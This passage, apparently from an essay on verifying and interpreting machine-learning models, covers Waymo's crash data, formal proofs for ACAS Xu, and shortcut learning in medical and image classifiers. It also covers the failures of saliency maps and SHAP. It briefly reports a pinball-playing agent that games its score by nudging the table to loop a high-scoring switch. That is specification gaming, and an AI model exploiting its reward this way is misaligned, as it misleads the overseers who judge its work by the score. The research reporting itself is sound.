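This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the streets where they operate. It also seriously challenges the view that people must understand a model before they can know it is safe. The crash rate reflects scenarios that nobody listed, and both the company and an outside body found a large difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers.

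However, the evidence covers only certain roads. Waymo has used human crash rates on surface streets for its comparison, which leaves out motorways. According to Waymo's figures for March 2026, about 90% of its driverless miles were in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where it hardly ever snows. The advantage also varies by city. Axios reports that IIHS found 76% fewer crashes than with human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. IIHS found slightly more crashes than with human drivers in Austin, though the sample there was small.

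The death rate remains hard to assess. Waymo's total is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires, so even a record without deaths would not quite pass. Their benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is also an average over all American roads, including rural highways, and may be the wrong comparison for city streets.

A crash rate also measures only crashes. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. If a car leaves a passenger somewhere dangerous at night, its crash rate doesn't change. Someone has to define failure before anyone can count failures, and that definition can be incomplete too.

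The biggest limitation of these figures is probably that they became available only after the cars had driven many millions of miles among the public. Waymo calls them "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its software is ready. The company had to rely on other evidence before the first driverless mile, and a hospital has to do the same before it uses a new diagnostic model.

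### Equal scores, different models

Even a large, fair test may not show engineers which model they have. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. The paper illustrates the problem with a simple epidemic model. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Early case counts therefore reveal the difference between the two rates but not either rate on its own.

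Transmission and recovery rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per day fit the early data of an epidemic as well as rates of 0.6 and 0.4, because both pairs give growth of 0.2 per day. But in the standard equations, the first pair leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of 6%. More early data of the same kind would not help anyone choose between them.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in large networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. All 50 got about 76% of ordinary test pictures right. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use data altered to check for a particular weakness. Accuracy varied many times as much among the copies on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. The researchers also trained several copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease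 from photographs of the retina. These copies did about equally well on photographs from camera types in the training data, but differed more on photographs from a new type.

A hospital that has validated one copy of such a model can't assume that a retrained copy with the same score will behave the same way in a new clinic. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the intended use. These can reveal a lot without anyone understanding the network, but as with the stars and moons, somebody has to think of testing different cameras.

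### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

A proof can cover every input in a range at once, so it doesn't rely on a sample of cases. The best-known example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, so developers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table using less memory. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system follows the instruction with the lowest score.

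Each network has 300 internal units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes its input on if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Katz and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), used this simple structure to prove properties of the networks:

1. Write the requirement as inequalities. For example, if the other aircraft is directly ahead and coming closer, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.
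2. Search for a violation, meaning an input in this range for which "clear of conflict" does have the lowest score.
3. If it were known which ReLUs are on and which are off, the whole network would be a linear function, and a standard algorithm could decide whether a violation exists. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.
4. To avoid trying them all, ignore the on-off rule at first, find a solution to the linear part, and repair the ReLUs that break the rule. Consider the "on" and "off" cases of a ReLU separately only if repairs keep failing.
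5. If the search finds a violation, engineers have a concrete example to study. If it rules out every possibility, the requirement holds for all inputs in the range.

Katz and colleagues proved the requirement in step 1 for all 42 networks they tried it on. They also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. They examined ten properties in total. Some were false for some networks, and in other cases the program ran out of time. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case time for every known method grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

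Someone who does not know what any of the network's 300 units does can run the program and get a guarantee that covers infinitely many situations, which no amount of testing could provide. Verification therefore does not always require people to understand the model.

### A proof needs a specification

People had to write the ten properties, however, so Doshi-Velez and Kim's incompleteness applies here too. The program checks only the requirements it receives. If nobody writes one for a dangerous situation, a network can satisfy every proved property and still give terrible advice there.

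ACAS Xu is unusually easy to specify. Its inputs are physical quantities, so "directly ahead" translates into a range of angles. To specify a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, engineers would need a formula for which pixel patterns contain a pedestrian, and they use machine learning because they don't have one.

Researchers therefore often prove a weaker property of image networks, that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture will not change the network's answer. This is useful against certain attacks, but a network can have this property and still give the wrong answer for the original picture, and the proof covers only pictures very similar to the ones somebody chose. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* that most work on verifying neural networks is local in this way.

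Verification programs have improved greatly since Reluplex. In 2022 an annual competition for them included an image network with more than 100 million parameters, though the programs only had to prove properties about very small changes to particular pictures. Proofs that models behave well across a broad range of conditions have not kept up with the models themselves. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) discuss large general-purpose models that physicists adapt to their own experiments. They think it is infeasible to prove that such a model will keep performing well under every relevant change in the data. They recommend systematic checks after training instead, but someone must still choose what to check.

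A proof also applies to a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini consider this a more fundamental problem than mistakes in the proof. The ACAS Xu proofs take the other aircraft's position as given, so they offer no protection if a faulty sensor misreports it. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false in practice. Without such records, it is hard to know how much confidence a proof should add.

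### Comparing a model with one that people trust

Wei and colleagues have a method that needs less of a specification. Engineers choose a reference model that they already consider safe, such as a medical point score that doctors have used for decades. They then look for the input on which the new model differs from it most. In symbols, they calculate the maximum deviation,

max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C,

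where f is the new model, f₀ is the reference model and D measures the difference between their outputs. C is the set of all inputs that could conceivably occur, however unlikely, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27 °C. A test score gives rare inputs little weight, whereas here a single one can determine the result.

For some readable models, a computer can find the exact answer quickly. A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests to an end point, or leaf, which has a fixed output. If the new model is a tree with 20 leaves and the reference is a tree with 10, the computer has to compare at most 200 pairs of leaves, even if the number of possible inputs is infinite.

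Additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input, are just as convenient. Suppose the earlier medical model with 30 yes-or-no inputs is additive, and the reference is a fixed baseline risk. The computer finds the highest score among the billion or so combinations by picking the answer that contributes more for each of the 30 inputs. Picking the answer that contributes less for each input gives the lowest score. One of these two scores is the furthest from the baseline.

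A computer can test a black box only by trying inputs and checking the outputs. For one search method, Wei and colleagues give a limit on how far the largest deviation found after q tries can fall below the true maximum. This limit shrinks in proportion to (ln q / q)^(1/(v + 2)), where v is larger when the maximum is harder to find. If v is 8, halving the limit takes more than a thousand times as many tries.

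Wei and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer interpretable models, and it is a good one. But the calculation depends on the model's structure, not on whether anyone has read it. A computer can compare a tree's leaves with those of the reference even when the tree has a million leaves, far too many for a person to follow. Wei and colleagues also get useful bounds for random forests, which average the outputs of many trees and which they do not regard as interpretable. On a data set about income, the upper bound fell as they added trees.

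People are needed to decide what a large deviation means. In a simulated mortgage case, Wei and colleagues used a decision tree as the reference and an additive model as the proposed replacement. The additive model favoured approval most strongly, relative to the tree, for applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52% of their income. The tree gave these applicants a low chance of approval, but the additive model gave a lot of weight to their requests for preapproval. An expert might well agree with the tree.

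The biggest disagreement in the other direction involved applicants with low incomes who wanted to borrow the full value of a cheap house. The tree put them in a broad group with a 65% chance of approval, while the new model gave them a much lower chance. Here an expert might prefer the new model. The experts could judge between the models because they could see which inputs caused the disagreement. A bank could not have worked out which model was right from the size of the deviation alone.

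The method also cannot find a mistake that both models share, since they agree on it. Any claim of safety then depends on the reference model, which people can trust only if they have studied it or used it for a long time.

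## What faulty reasoning has inspection found behind good accuracy scores?

Models that learn from the same data can make the same mistake and all still score well. In the best-known case, researchers in Pittsburgh in the 1990s built models to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. The models were accurate, but at least two treated asthma as a sign of low risk.

### Pneumonia and asthma

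*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, including a neural network, logistic regression and a program that learns if-then rules. The study used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. About 11% of the patients died. Among the 30% of test patients whom each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died, and the eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

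In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues report that the project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients rated "low risk". One set of learned rules rated 1,521 test patients low risk, and 15 of them died, which meets the target.

However, in one of the project's data sets, the rule learner also found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average. A model that rated them as low risk could have led doctors to send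 them home.

The test set could not reveal this fault because its asthma patients had also received intensive care. The rule correctly predicted their survival, so it would have improved the model's score.

People caught the fault because they could read the rule and knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A reader without medical knowledge might have accepted the rule. Doctors could not have objected to the same pattern in the neural network, where it would have been spread over about 600 weights. Reading the rules still took some effort, since the rule sets Cooper and colleagues tested had 90 to 427 rules each.

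The researchers assumed the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct that pattern, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get unusually intensive care and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for real patients, although the network was more accurate. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

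Caruana worked on the original study but published this account about two decades later, and neither of the two 1990s papers includes the asthma rule. But both warn that the data covered only hospital patients, so a low risk of death in hospital might not mean a low risk at home. The researchers could see this weakness in the data without any explanation of a model, but the rule identified a specific group of patients whom the weakness would endanger.

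The researchers could also have tested the neural network by switching the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" for every patient and checking whether the predicted risk fell. They could easily have repeated this for every yes-or-no entry. Such a test is itself a crude explanation of the model, and someone with medical knowledge would still have had to look at the results.

Sometimes people can find a similar fault from the data alone. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* describes 18,715 pneumonia cases from the late 1990s, which researchers sorted into classes by severity. The apparently healthiest class had almost twice the death rate of the next one. This didn't match the rates they expected from earlier work, so the researchers read the records by hand. They found that when very ill patients died in the emergency department, staff had spent little time writing down symptoms,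 so the patients looked healthy in the records. A model trained on these records might have learned to associate few recorded symptoms with a higher risk of death.

### A model made of graphs

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model. Besides a contribution from each feature, their version includes some pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

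Here p is the patient's probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and the left-hand side is the log-odds. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, learned from the data. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features, such as age and cancer, and can be drawn as a heat map. The pneumonia model has 46 features and 10 pairs, so a doctor can inspect the whole model in 56 graphs.

This did not reduce accuracy. Caruana and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The additive model with pairs scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

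To see how the sum works, take a patient of 86 with asthma and a fever above 41.5 °C. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Age adds 0.35 and the fever adds about 1. Suppose that asthma contributes −0.3 (an invented figure, for illustration) and everything else contributes nothing. The total is then −1.15, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^1.15), or 24%. An expert can change the asthma graph without touching the others:

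| Contribution of asthma | Total | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (as learned) | −1.15 | 24% |
| 0 (removed) | −0.85 | 30% |
| +0.3 (redrawn by an expert) | −0.55 | 37% |

The real model had again learned that asthma lowers risk. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, which the researchers of the 1990s had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients get care earlier and more aggressively, but wanted to investigate before editing the model. These two patterns are better evidence for the value of inspection than asthma is, because nobody was looking for them. It is still unclear whether they are faults. As Caruana and colleagues point out, the graphs show how the model calculates its prediction, not what causes death.

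Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built an editing tool and used it on this same model with a physician. They set the effect of asthma to zero. They also found that the predicted risk dropped suddenly after age 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger. Physicians feared that very old patients would miss out on care, so the team raised the curve to match slightly younger patients. This edit affected 28 of 5,000 sampled patients, misclassified two more of them and lowered accuracy by 0.0004, so an engineer who judged it by accuracy alone would have rejected it.

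No one can tell from the data whether such an edit is right, because the data include nobody with asthma who was treated at home. Wang and colleagues call their asthma edit conservative and say further experiments are needed. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) discusses another repair, adding the treatment as a feature and retraining the model.

Wang and colleagues found a possible treatment effect in a second model, which was trained on data from 26,564 patients to predict whether children needed treatment for sepsis and had an AUC of 0.865. The predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104 °F, and the physician could think of no physiological reason for it. Doctors may give these children fever medicine and wait to see if it works, so that sepsis treatment starts too late to be counted. The physician flattened the dip, worried that a child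 might die if the model failed to raise an alarm.

### A horse classifier that read the copyright tag

The asthma pattern came from real medical practice, but other faults come from accidents in data collection. Researchers often call these faults "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing their face.

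Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a classifier that recognised horses in a similarly indirect way. They studied a deep neural network and a model based on an older technique called Fisher vectors, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both models had excellent test scores for horses.

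The researchers compared them using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score among the parts of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the output. The resulting heat map for the neural network was brightest on the horse and its rider, while the one for the Fisher-vector model was brightest in the lower left corner, where there was a small copyright tag.

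About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the photographs came from Flickr and that neither the competition's organisers nor its participants noticed the tags for many years. In the Fisher vector experiments in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so reading the tag was as useful in testing as in training.

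Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the heat map by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher-vector model became much less confident, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector model's answer switched from "car" to "horse".

An explanation showed that the classifier was relying on a copyright tag in the corner of the horse photographs, which readers could recognize as a fault without special knowledge. A test on photographs from another source might have shown a drop in accuracy, but it would not have identified the tag as the cause.

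The neural network had a shortcut as well, but the researchers missed it when they looked through its heat maps for all 20 kinds of object. They found it only with a partly automated method that computes heat maps for a whole set of pictures, groups similar ones, and shows people the groups. One group of aeroplane heat maps had bright borders. The network needed square pictures, so software had padded the edges, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

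Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that played a video pinball game better than people. The heat maps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch indefinitely. On a real machine, such nudging would soon end the game. A patient observer could have noticed this strategy by watching the network play, but the researchers argue that the heat maps made it obvious much sooner.

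### X-ray models that recognised where the picture came from

In medicine, tests at other hospitals have exposed some of the clearest cases. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. A model could therefore do well by recognising the hospital, and ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

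Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. It scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. They also showed that a network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly from an X-ray. Heat maps suggested that one clue was the metal markers technicians place on patients to show left and right, which differ between hospitals.

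The drop in Indiana was the evidence that something was wrong, and the known difference in pneumonia rates suggested what it was. The heat maps only added detail and could not show how much of the score came from recognising the hospital, since a network may identify the hospital from faint differences spread across the whole image.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so a model could learn to use any difference between the collections as a sign of the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on data of this kind. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same sources but below 0.8 on X-rays from elsewhere.

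DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps, and also trained a second kind of network to alter X-rays so that the first would rate them as more or less likely to show COVID-19. Both methods highlighted features outside the lungs, such as text markers and the edges of the image. The test on outside data showed that the networks were unreliable, and these methods helped to explain why. But a statistician who knew how the data were assembled could have predicted the problem before anyone trained a model.

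Thomas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning modeling practices to support the principles of AI and ethics*, cite a review of 62 studies that used machine learning to detect or predict COVID-19 from X-rays and CT scans. Every study had a methodological flaw, such as failing to explain important modelling decisions or leaving out validation experiments. The reviewers could find these flaws by reading the papers, without looking inside the networks.

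### Rulers and ink on the skin

Dermatologists often put a ruler next to a mole that worries them, so photographs with rulers are more likely to show cancer. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) report in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* that their network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.

Surgeons also mark suspicious moles with violet ink. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink affected a commercial network for detecting melanoma. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without ink. The network raised false alarms for 17 of the harmless moles without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped out the ink, false alarms fell to three. They advised doctors not to mark the skin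 before taking pictures for such a network.

People who knew how dermatologists work suspected that the ink might affect the network's output, and a simple experiment confirmed it. Anyone with access to the network could have run that experiment, and someone who hadn't suspected the ink would have got the idea from a heat map that highlighted it.

### Why the published cases do not give a success rate

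These cases show that inspection can find serious errors behind good scores, but not how often it does, because researchers are much more likely to publish a striking fault than an inspection that found nothing. Ten published faults could come from inspecting 20 models or 2,000. Nobody can count the faults that inspection missed, also, unless another method finds them later, as happened with the aeroplanes.

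*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could find faulty reasoning behind plausible answers, but says that people often discover such faults by chance or intuition. In one example, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers experimented with the inputs and found that, on popular data sets, models could often get the answer right after seeing only one of the two sentences. Lee and colleagues hope that inspection will one day find such shortcuts without anyone having to guess them beforehand, but they think its methods must become more reliable first.

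Wang and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists, all of whom had seen counterintuitive patterns in models they had developed. This is a little evidence that such patterns are common, but the researchers recruited these data scientists through a software library for readable models, so the interviewees were probably more likely than most to look for them.

A counterintuitive pattern may also turn out to be reasonable. In an exercise with a loan model, the seven participants saw that applicants with very little debt got lower scores than those with slightly more. Five of them thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have no experience of repaying it. Two of those five changed the pattern anyway, one because they thought a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. Another left it in place, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert. The participants could discuss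 the pattern once they had seen it, but they couldn't tell from inspection whether the model was wrong.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Researchers can avoid the selection effect by planting a fault and counting how many people find it. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, did this with a classifier for huskies and wolves. They made the classifier bad on purpose, though people often cite it as a model that went wrong by accident. They chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and the classifier learned to detect snow.

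The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the pictures again with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered the same questions.

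| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped a lot, since 13 more students mentioned snow after seeing them. But 12 had already thought of snow from the pictures alone, and 17 did not trust the classifier before they saw an explanation. The classifier's two mistakes had given them a strong hint. Staff at a hospital whose model has made no visible mistakes would have no such hint, so they would find it harder to notice that something was wrong.

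Snow is also easy to recognise in a highlighted picture, whereas the difference between two hospitals' X-rays may not be. The study had no control group that looked at the same ten pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

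## Can an explanation misdescribe the model, and is a model that people can read the remedy?

A convincing explanation can be wrong about the model. Researchers have found saliency maps that hardly depend on what a network has learned. Others have proved that people cannot always infer from a SHAP score how a model would respond to a change in its input. Cynthia Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read. Such models are usually almost as accurate as black boxes on tabular data, but her case is much weaker for images and text.

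### Randomising the network

If a saliency map shows what a trained network relies on, the map should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrawing the maps each time. For a picture of a junco, a small bird, Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps for the trained network as for one with entirely random weights, which could not recognise anything. Plain gradient maps did change, as did those from GradCAM, which uses a late layer of the network.

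In a second test, the researchers trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels. The network memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. For a handwritten 0, the Guided Backpropagation map still marked most of the digit as evidence, which would have reassured anyone who expected the network to use the digit's shape.

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the maps that failed looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. A heat map that outlines a tumour may therefore show only that the tumour has a sharp edge.

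For some other methods, the result depends on how one compares the maps. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a blank picture and the real one. People could still make out the bird in its maps after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had become unrelated to the original almost as soon as the randomising began. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising the weights changed the maps from every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified.

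A method that fails this test can't help debug a network. Passing doesn't show that a method is accurate, because a map can depend on the weights and still describe them poorly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complement to others because the test has known shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes attributions report at least one such test.

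### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

A map could depend on the network and still fail to reveal a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For some networks, they altered the training pictures of one class by adding a hospital tag or stripes, or by blurring the background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if making the same change to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

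When an X-ray contained the tag, the maps highlighted it, but they also tended to do so for networks that did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a fault. When an X-ray had no tag, the map showed no clear sign of the fault. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some of the participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for a classifier that did rely on one:

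| What participants saw | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |

The concept test measures how much the output depends on a user-defined idea, such as stripes. The only people who clearly rejected the classifier were those who knew about the shortcuts and had this test. Explanations made people who had not been warned more doubtful, but their median rating was only neutral. The doubt among those shown the influential training pictures may not reflect any insight, since people who saw these pictures also gave a sound classifier a 3.

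The toughest condition in Adebayo and colleagues' study is harsher than real life because it assumes that the user never sees a picture with the shortcut. In the earlier example, about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag, so anyone who looked through enough heat maps would come across it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods and argues that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts.

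### A planted bias that the maps did highlight

Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*. They made 2,002 artificial brain scans by deforming a standard brain, and simulated disease by changing the shape of one region on the left side. In one version of the data, they also changed a neighbouring region in 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones, so that a network could use it as a shortcut.

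A network trained on this version was 87.7% accurate, compared with 84.8% for one trained on the same brains without the planted change. The shortcut raised accuracy, as it did with asthma. But the network wrongly diagnosed 27% of the healthy brains that had the planted change and 8% of those without it.

The saliency maps highlighted both the diseased region and the region with the planted change. The researchers then weighted the training data so that the planted change no longer predicted disease. In the new network's maps, the region with the planted change was only about as bright as it had been without the change.

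These maps were made with SmoothGrad, the same method that had helped so little in the dog study. The main difference is that Stanley and colleagues knew which region they had altered, so they could measure its brightness, average it over ten scans, and compare the result with that from a network trained on otherwise identical brains. A hospital has no such comparison, so a radiologist who saw two bright regions would not know whether the second was a shortcut or a real sign of the disease.

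### Different models with the same SHAP score

The earlier example of fever and cough showed that a positive SHAP score for a symptom does not mean that curing it would lower the predicted sickness. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this kind of failure is general.

A model with one feature is enough to see the problem. Suppose that a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 by income alone, and that the bank has five past applicants for comparison. With a single feature, the SHAP score is just the model's output minus its average output. Here are four possible models and the SHAP score that each would give an applicant who earns $50,000:

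| Model | Output at $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | Average | SHAP score at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 | +20 |
| B | 0 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 30 | +20 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 | +20 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The applicant wants to know whether earning a little more would help. It would help under model A, hurt under model B, and make no difference under model C, yet income has a SHAP score of +20 in all three. Model D treats incomes between $40,000 and $60,000 exactly as model A does, but income's SHAP score in model D is 0. The score depends on how the model treats people who earn $10,000 or $90,000, which is irrelevant to the applicant's question.

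The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. And if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature must get the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for flexible models such as neural networks, any score is compatible with any behaviour near the case in question. So for any rule that uses only the score to decide, for example, whether the model responds to a feature,

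sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of finding none when none exists. Someone who ignores the model and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, so a sum of 1 guarantees nothing better than guessing.

This is a worst case over all the models that a network could represent, and the methods might work better on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tables of data and three collections of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, often did much better on the tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image tests were about single pixels, though, and a doctor would want to know about something larger.

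Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. To find out whether an X-ray model uses a watermark of ten pixels, an engineer can vary those pixels and see whether the output changes. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This is much more reliable than an attribution, but it requires someone to think of testing the watermark.

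### Explanations of random networks, and tests that disagree

All these failures can happen by accident, but developers can also build a model so that its explanations mislead people.

Newer methods have some of the same problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which researchers found features that seemed meaningful in language models with random weights. In *Position* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues add that automatically written descriptions of such features can score highly even when the structure they describe is random. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation is useful only if it could show that the explanation is wrong.

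Choosing a test of faithfulness is also hard. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a network that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They used a common test called deletion, which removes the parts of the scan that a saliency map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how fast the network's confidence falls. A lower score means a faster fall, and so a more faithful map.

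When the researchers painted the removed parts black, the maps looked almost worthless, because the best one scored 0.346 and a random ranking scored 0.355. When they excluded those parts from the network's calculation instead, the best maps scored 0.336 and the random ranking scored 0.512. The scores probably differed because black patches are unlike anything in the training scans, so the network loses confidence wherever the patches are placed. The order of the best methods also changed.

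Most of the maps highlighted the lesion in a malignant scan, but their faithfulness scores differed a lot. A hospital that chose the map its radiologists found most sensible could therefore easily choose one of the less faithful ones. The network was right only 57% of the time, and Poolpol and colleagues do not know whether the same methods would do best on a more accurate one.

### Rudin's argument

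Rudin thinks better explanation methods would not solve the problem. If an explanation matched a black-box model completely, it would be the same model in a form people could understand, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. She concludes that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

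An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model calculates them. In the criminal justice data Rudin has studied, race is correlated with age and criminal history. A rule based on race could therefore reproduce many predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history. A defendant who read that rule as an explanation would wrongly believe that the model had used their race.

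An explanation can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so neither explains why the network would choose one label over the other.

I find the next step in the argument less secure than the first, because an incomplete explanation can still be true. For example, saying that the earlier medical model sends every patient under 40 home omits almost everything about the model, but it is true of all those patients. Rudin's dilemma applies to explanations used as substitutes for the whole model, or for its reasoning in a particular case, without any indication of where they fail. LIME and SHAP are usually used this way.

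### A point score worked by hand

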